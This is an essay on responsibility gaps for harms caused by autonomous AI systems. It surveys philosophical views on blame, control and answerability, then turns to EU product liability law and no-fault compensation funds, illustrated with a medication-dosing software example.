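In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, Peter Königs (2022) defines a gap as a case where a system's autonomy is the reason nobody is responsible for what it did. He thinks gaps might exist but that it is unclear when. He imagines an engineer who sends out a self-driving vehicle without trying to identify or reduce its risks. She cannot predict exactly what it will do, but she is plainly to blame if it injures someone. Gaps can therefore arise only if nobody was careless or malicious. Königs asks his opponents to describe conduct that would deserve blame if it led an ordinary machine to cause harm, but not if the machine were autonomous. He thinks they have not done so.

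This also answers the fear that responsibility gaps would encourage carelessness. If a gap excuses only careful people, careless ones still face blame, punishment and claims for damages. The reply is sound in principle, but it works only if others can tell who was careful. A developer whose carelessness is evident only from its own test records has less to fear than Königs suggests. This is another reason to make developers prove that their systems are reliable.

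Königs also rejects Sparrow's argument, made about autonomous weapons, that it is disrespectful to let someone die when nobody can answer for the death. He points out that there are other ways to show respect, such as a monument or a minute's silence, and that the best is probably to do everything possible to avoid killing civilians. The hospital's equivalent would be to choose the method that injures fewer patients. An injured patient might still reasonably want more, such as an explanation.

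Marc Champagne finds this position inconsistent. *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* (2025) compares a responsibility gap to a calamity, which is bad by definition, so anyone who admits that such gaps exist has already admitted that they are a problem. Champagne adds that asking engineers to foresee what a truly autonomous machine will do is useless, because such a machine makes its own choices, whoever built it. In his view, society can only refuse to release such machines or make people accept the consequences beforehand.

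The argument from definition is weak, because calling something a "gap" does not show that anything valuable is missing. Few people would call it a gap when a good drug has a rare side effect. Champagne's second point is stronger, but it applies only to machines with something like free will, which the dosing software lacks. Its developer cannot predict each mistake but can estimate how many there will be and look for the patients most likely to suffer them. Even for the machines Champagne has in mind, his own remedy implies that people can deserve blame for releasing them.

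In *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, Oimann and Tollon think much of this dispute repeats an older one about how much the "reactive attitudes", such as resentment and gratitude, matter to responsibility. An injured patient may be angry even if nobody was careless. Philosophers disagree about whether her anger is evidence that someone ought to answer for her injury, or just a natural reaction to being hurt.

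### From blame to control

*The risks of autonomous machines* (Hindriks and Veluwenkamp, 2023) concludes that there are no responsibility gaps. It argues that some harms are nobody's fault, and that people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly to blame for the rest. A drunk driver who can no longer control his car is to blame because he chose to drink and drive. Likewise, an engineer whose earlier negligence led to a self-driving car's crash can be to blame for it, even if she was nowhere near.

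Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, go further and call the concept of a responsibility gap incoherent. By their definition, a gap exists only when blame is fitting but no human can be blamed. They argue that if blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone, and there can't be a reason to do something impossible. This proof depends on their definition, because many people use the term for a harm that merely seems to call for blame when nobody deserves it, and that involves no contradiction. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) also finds the existing concept defective, and proposes replacing it with two narrower ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

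Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think the real danger is a "control gap". A machine has one if it controls its actions less well than it should and so exposes people to unacceptable risk. They compare a drunk driver with a sober one who crashes because the sun is in her eyes. Her accident is tragic, but the risk was acceptable and she is not to blame. Designers, manufacturers and regulators have a duty to close control gaps, for example through safety engineering or meaningful human control.

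This approach suits the dosing software well because people can judge whether the risk is acceptable before anyone is hurt, rather than asking who is to blame for one injury. The risk was probably acceptable for most patients, but not for those with kidney disease, and the people who should have reduced it are indirectly to blame. Deciding what is acceptable is difficult, though. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks suggest that the limit may be stricter for machines than for humans, because people forgive some flaws as part of being human. If so, software that is only slightly safer than a pharmacist might not be safe enough.

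### Gaps that might be welcome

Danaher argues that some responsibility gaps are good. His argument concerns tragic choices, in which someone must sacrifice one moral obligation to another and will feel tainted whatever they do. Doctors faced such choices early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when they had to decide who got a ventilator.

Danaher describes three ways to cope with a tragic choice. People can persuade themselves that it isn't tragic, leave it to someone else, or make it themselves and live with the result. Leaving it to another person only moves the burden. Facebook's content moderators, for example, spare users the sight of traumatic material by looking at it themselves. A machine could make the choice without suffering, but Danaher thinks this relieves people of the burden only if they don't insist on holding a human responsible for the choice.

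The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci objects that nobody can get rid of responsibility by delegating. If hospital managers let a machine divide their budget, they are as responsible for the result as if they had divided it themselves. Danaher accepts that they are responsible for choosing to delegate. But he thinks that choice can be justified even if every division of the budget would leave some patients worse off, and that it was often unfair to blame people for tragic choices in the first place.

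Danaher's argument gives the fifth clause little support in ordinary cases. A blood thinner has a correct dose, so a wrong dose is a mistake, not a tragic choice. He also limits his argument to systems that people have good reason to consider reliable and that take account of the moral trade-offs. Even then, he would welcome handing over some decisions that the Declaration's clause on final decisions reserves for people, since few things affect a person's life more than whether she gets a ventilator. Handing over decisions also creates a risk of abuse. Danaher discusses the objection that companies could use machines to obscure their part in a harm, which its proponents call "agency laundering".

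### Responsibility without fault

Someone can be blameless but still have a special connection to a harm. Bernard Williams, a British moral philosopher, imagined a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Williams called what the driver would feel "agent-regret". It differs from a bystander's sadness because the driver wishes his own actions had not led to the death. It would be strange, and rather chilling, if the driver dismissed the death as bad luck.

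Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, builds on this observation about feelings to argue that people are morally answerable for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm, even if they did everything they should have done. The lorry driver therefore owes the child's parents an answer. He should explain what happened, assure them that he took care and acknowledge his part in it. Kiener bases this on an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. If a father cannot take his children to the beach as he promised, the promise still gives him a reason to do the next best thing, such as going the next day.

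Kiener then applies this to a self-driving car. An engineer, Carol, has designed it to speed up when the road looks clear, and its owner, Dan, has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip less well in the wet. One day the car mistakes a brief gap in the fog for a clear road, accelerates and skids. Neither the design nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash, and neither person was at fault, but both are answerable. Testers, regulators and many others may also be answerable. Kiener concludes that AI creates an abundance of responsibility instead of a gap, and that the challenge is to deal with this abundance in practice.

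Other philosophers disagree. David Shoemaker denies that the lorry driver is answerable, because the accident did not reflect his judgement and gives him no reason to act differently in future. Kiener admits that his own argument is not conclusive, but it best explains why it would be wrong for the driver to walk away. His view is also compatible with the fifth clause, which rules out only blame. After a wrong dose, the developer and the hospital would owe the patient an honest explanation even if both had been careful. Since 30 separate apologies would be of little use to her, it would help to appoint one person to give that explanation.

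In 2016 the philosopher Luciano Floridi proposed a broader "faultless responsibility" for networks of people and machines, in which many harmless actions can add up to a harmful result. By default, everyone whose actions contributed is fully responsible, whatever they intended, although good reasons can override this. Floridi borrowed the idea partly from the training of neural networks, which traces an error back through the network and adjusts all the connections that contributed to it. Holding everyone responsible makes sense as a way to get them to improve the system, but it would be unfair as a basis for blame, because a nurse who gave one wrong dose in good faith would be blamed as much as the company that designed the software.

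People might also choose to take responsibility. In an earlier article, *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?*, Kiener asks whether certain people could take responsibility for harm caused by AI simply by declaring that they do. Anthropic did something similar when it promised to repair its security tests as if it alone were responsible. Such a promise can create a duty to put things right, but making one doesn't mean a person was careless. An injured patient may care more about whether the promise includes compensation.

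### Strict liability for software

Danaher cites a European Commission report on self-driving cars that distinguishes a culpability gap, where nobody can be blamed, from a compensation gap, where nobody can be made to pay for the harm. Filling one gap does not require filling the other. Königs points out that it may be fair to make people pay for harm they caused even if they don't deserve blame.

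The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) works on this basis, making manufacturers strictly liable for injuries caused by defective products. Lawyers disputed whether software counted as a product under the 1985 directive it replaces. The new directive expressly covers software, including AI systems, but not free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. It applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, and the old rules still cover earlier ones.

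EU countries have until the same date to write the directive into their own laws. Germany's cabinet approved a bill in December 2025. If a country misses that deadline, a patient there generally cannot rely on the directive in a claim against a private company. The court must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as possible, but cannot rewrite that law.

A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts must consider the product's foreseeable uses, the effects of any ability it has to learn after release, and the particular needs of the people it is meant for. The dosing software might therefore be defective because of its high error rate for kidney patients. It would not be defective merely because a competitor later sold something better.

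The patient normally has to prove the defect, her injury and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier in several ways:

- If her claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as test records. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use.
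- If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, she may only have to show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely.

The manufacturer can try to rebut each presumption. It also has a defence if scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect when the company released the product or while it still controlled it. The standard is the most advanced knowledge available, not what the company itself knew. A developer that never tested its software on kidney patients could not use this defence, because a simple test would have revealed the problem. Countries that already denied manufacturers the defence, such as Finland and Luxembourg, may continue to do so.

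The directive is stricter about systems that learn than Matthias expected the law to be. A manufacturer is usually not liable for a defect that appeared only after the sale, but this exemption does not apply if the defect came from software or updates under its control. The company whose scoring model retrains itself every night could not avoid liability by arguing that the model had no defect when the bank bought it.

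That would not help the loan applicant, however, because the directive does not cover purely financial losses, such as those from a refused loan. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data.

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims that depend on fault. It would have given victims access to evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, made courts presume that a defendant's fault had influenced what the AI did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect agreement on it, and it did so later that year. Claims against a careless hospital or bank therefore still depend mostly on national rules about fault and proof.

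### Victims whom nobody has to pay

A patient injured by reliable dosing software may receive no compensation. When a factory makes a million bottles and one explodes, that bottle is clearly defective because it differs from the rest. But every copy of the software is the same, and one mistake in 10,000 doses is part of its normal performance. She could argue that patients are entitled to expect the right dose every time, and some courts may agree. If the court rejects that argument, she has no claim against the manufacturer. If the hospital and the nurse were careful, she has no negligence claim against them either.

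The injured patient might have been better off financially if a pharmacist had made the mistake. A pharmacist who miscalculates a dose has often been careless, so many of the 300 patients injured under the old method could have won compensation. The software injures only 100 patients, but perhaps none of them could win any. Selbst predicted this result for AI tools in general, and the new directive only partly prevents it.

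Insurance or a no-fault fund could pay these patients without anyone having to prove a defect or carelessness. New Zealand has compensated people this way since 1974 for accidental injuries, including many from medical treatment, and in return largely bars them from suing for damages. The United States has a narrower fund for people injured by certain vaccines, funded by a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. Vaccines are a close parallel to reliable AI because they protect far more people than they harm, and some of the harm is nobody's fault.

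For the dosing software, such a fund would be cheap. Paying £30,000 to each of 100 patients would cost £3 million, or £3 per dose before administrative costs. All the patients benefit from the lower risk of injury, so it is fair for them, or the hospitals that treat them, to share the cost of the injuries that remain. This is supported by the Declaration's solidarity principle, which says that AI should contribute to a more equitable distribution of individual and collective risks.

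A fund would still have to decide which injuries the software caused. This is fairly easy for a wrong dose, which an expert can check afterwards, but much harder for a forecast. If a system puts someone's risk of lung cancer at 7 per cent and he then develops the disease, the forecast may still have been accurate. Refused loans would be harder still, because nobody can be sure that an applicant would have repaid.

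The main objection is that developers will take less care if a fund pays for their mistakes. To prevent this, patients could keep the right to sue a careless company, or the fund could recover its costs from that company. The fund could also charge each developer according to the injuries its system causes. A developer that halved its errors would then pay half as much, even if nobody could have blamed it for the earlier errors.
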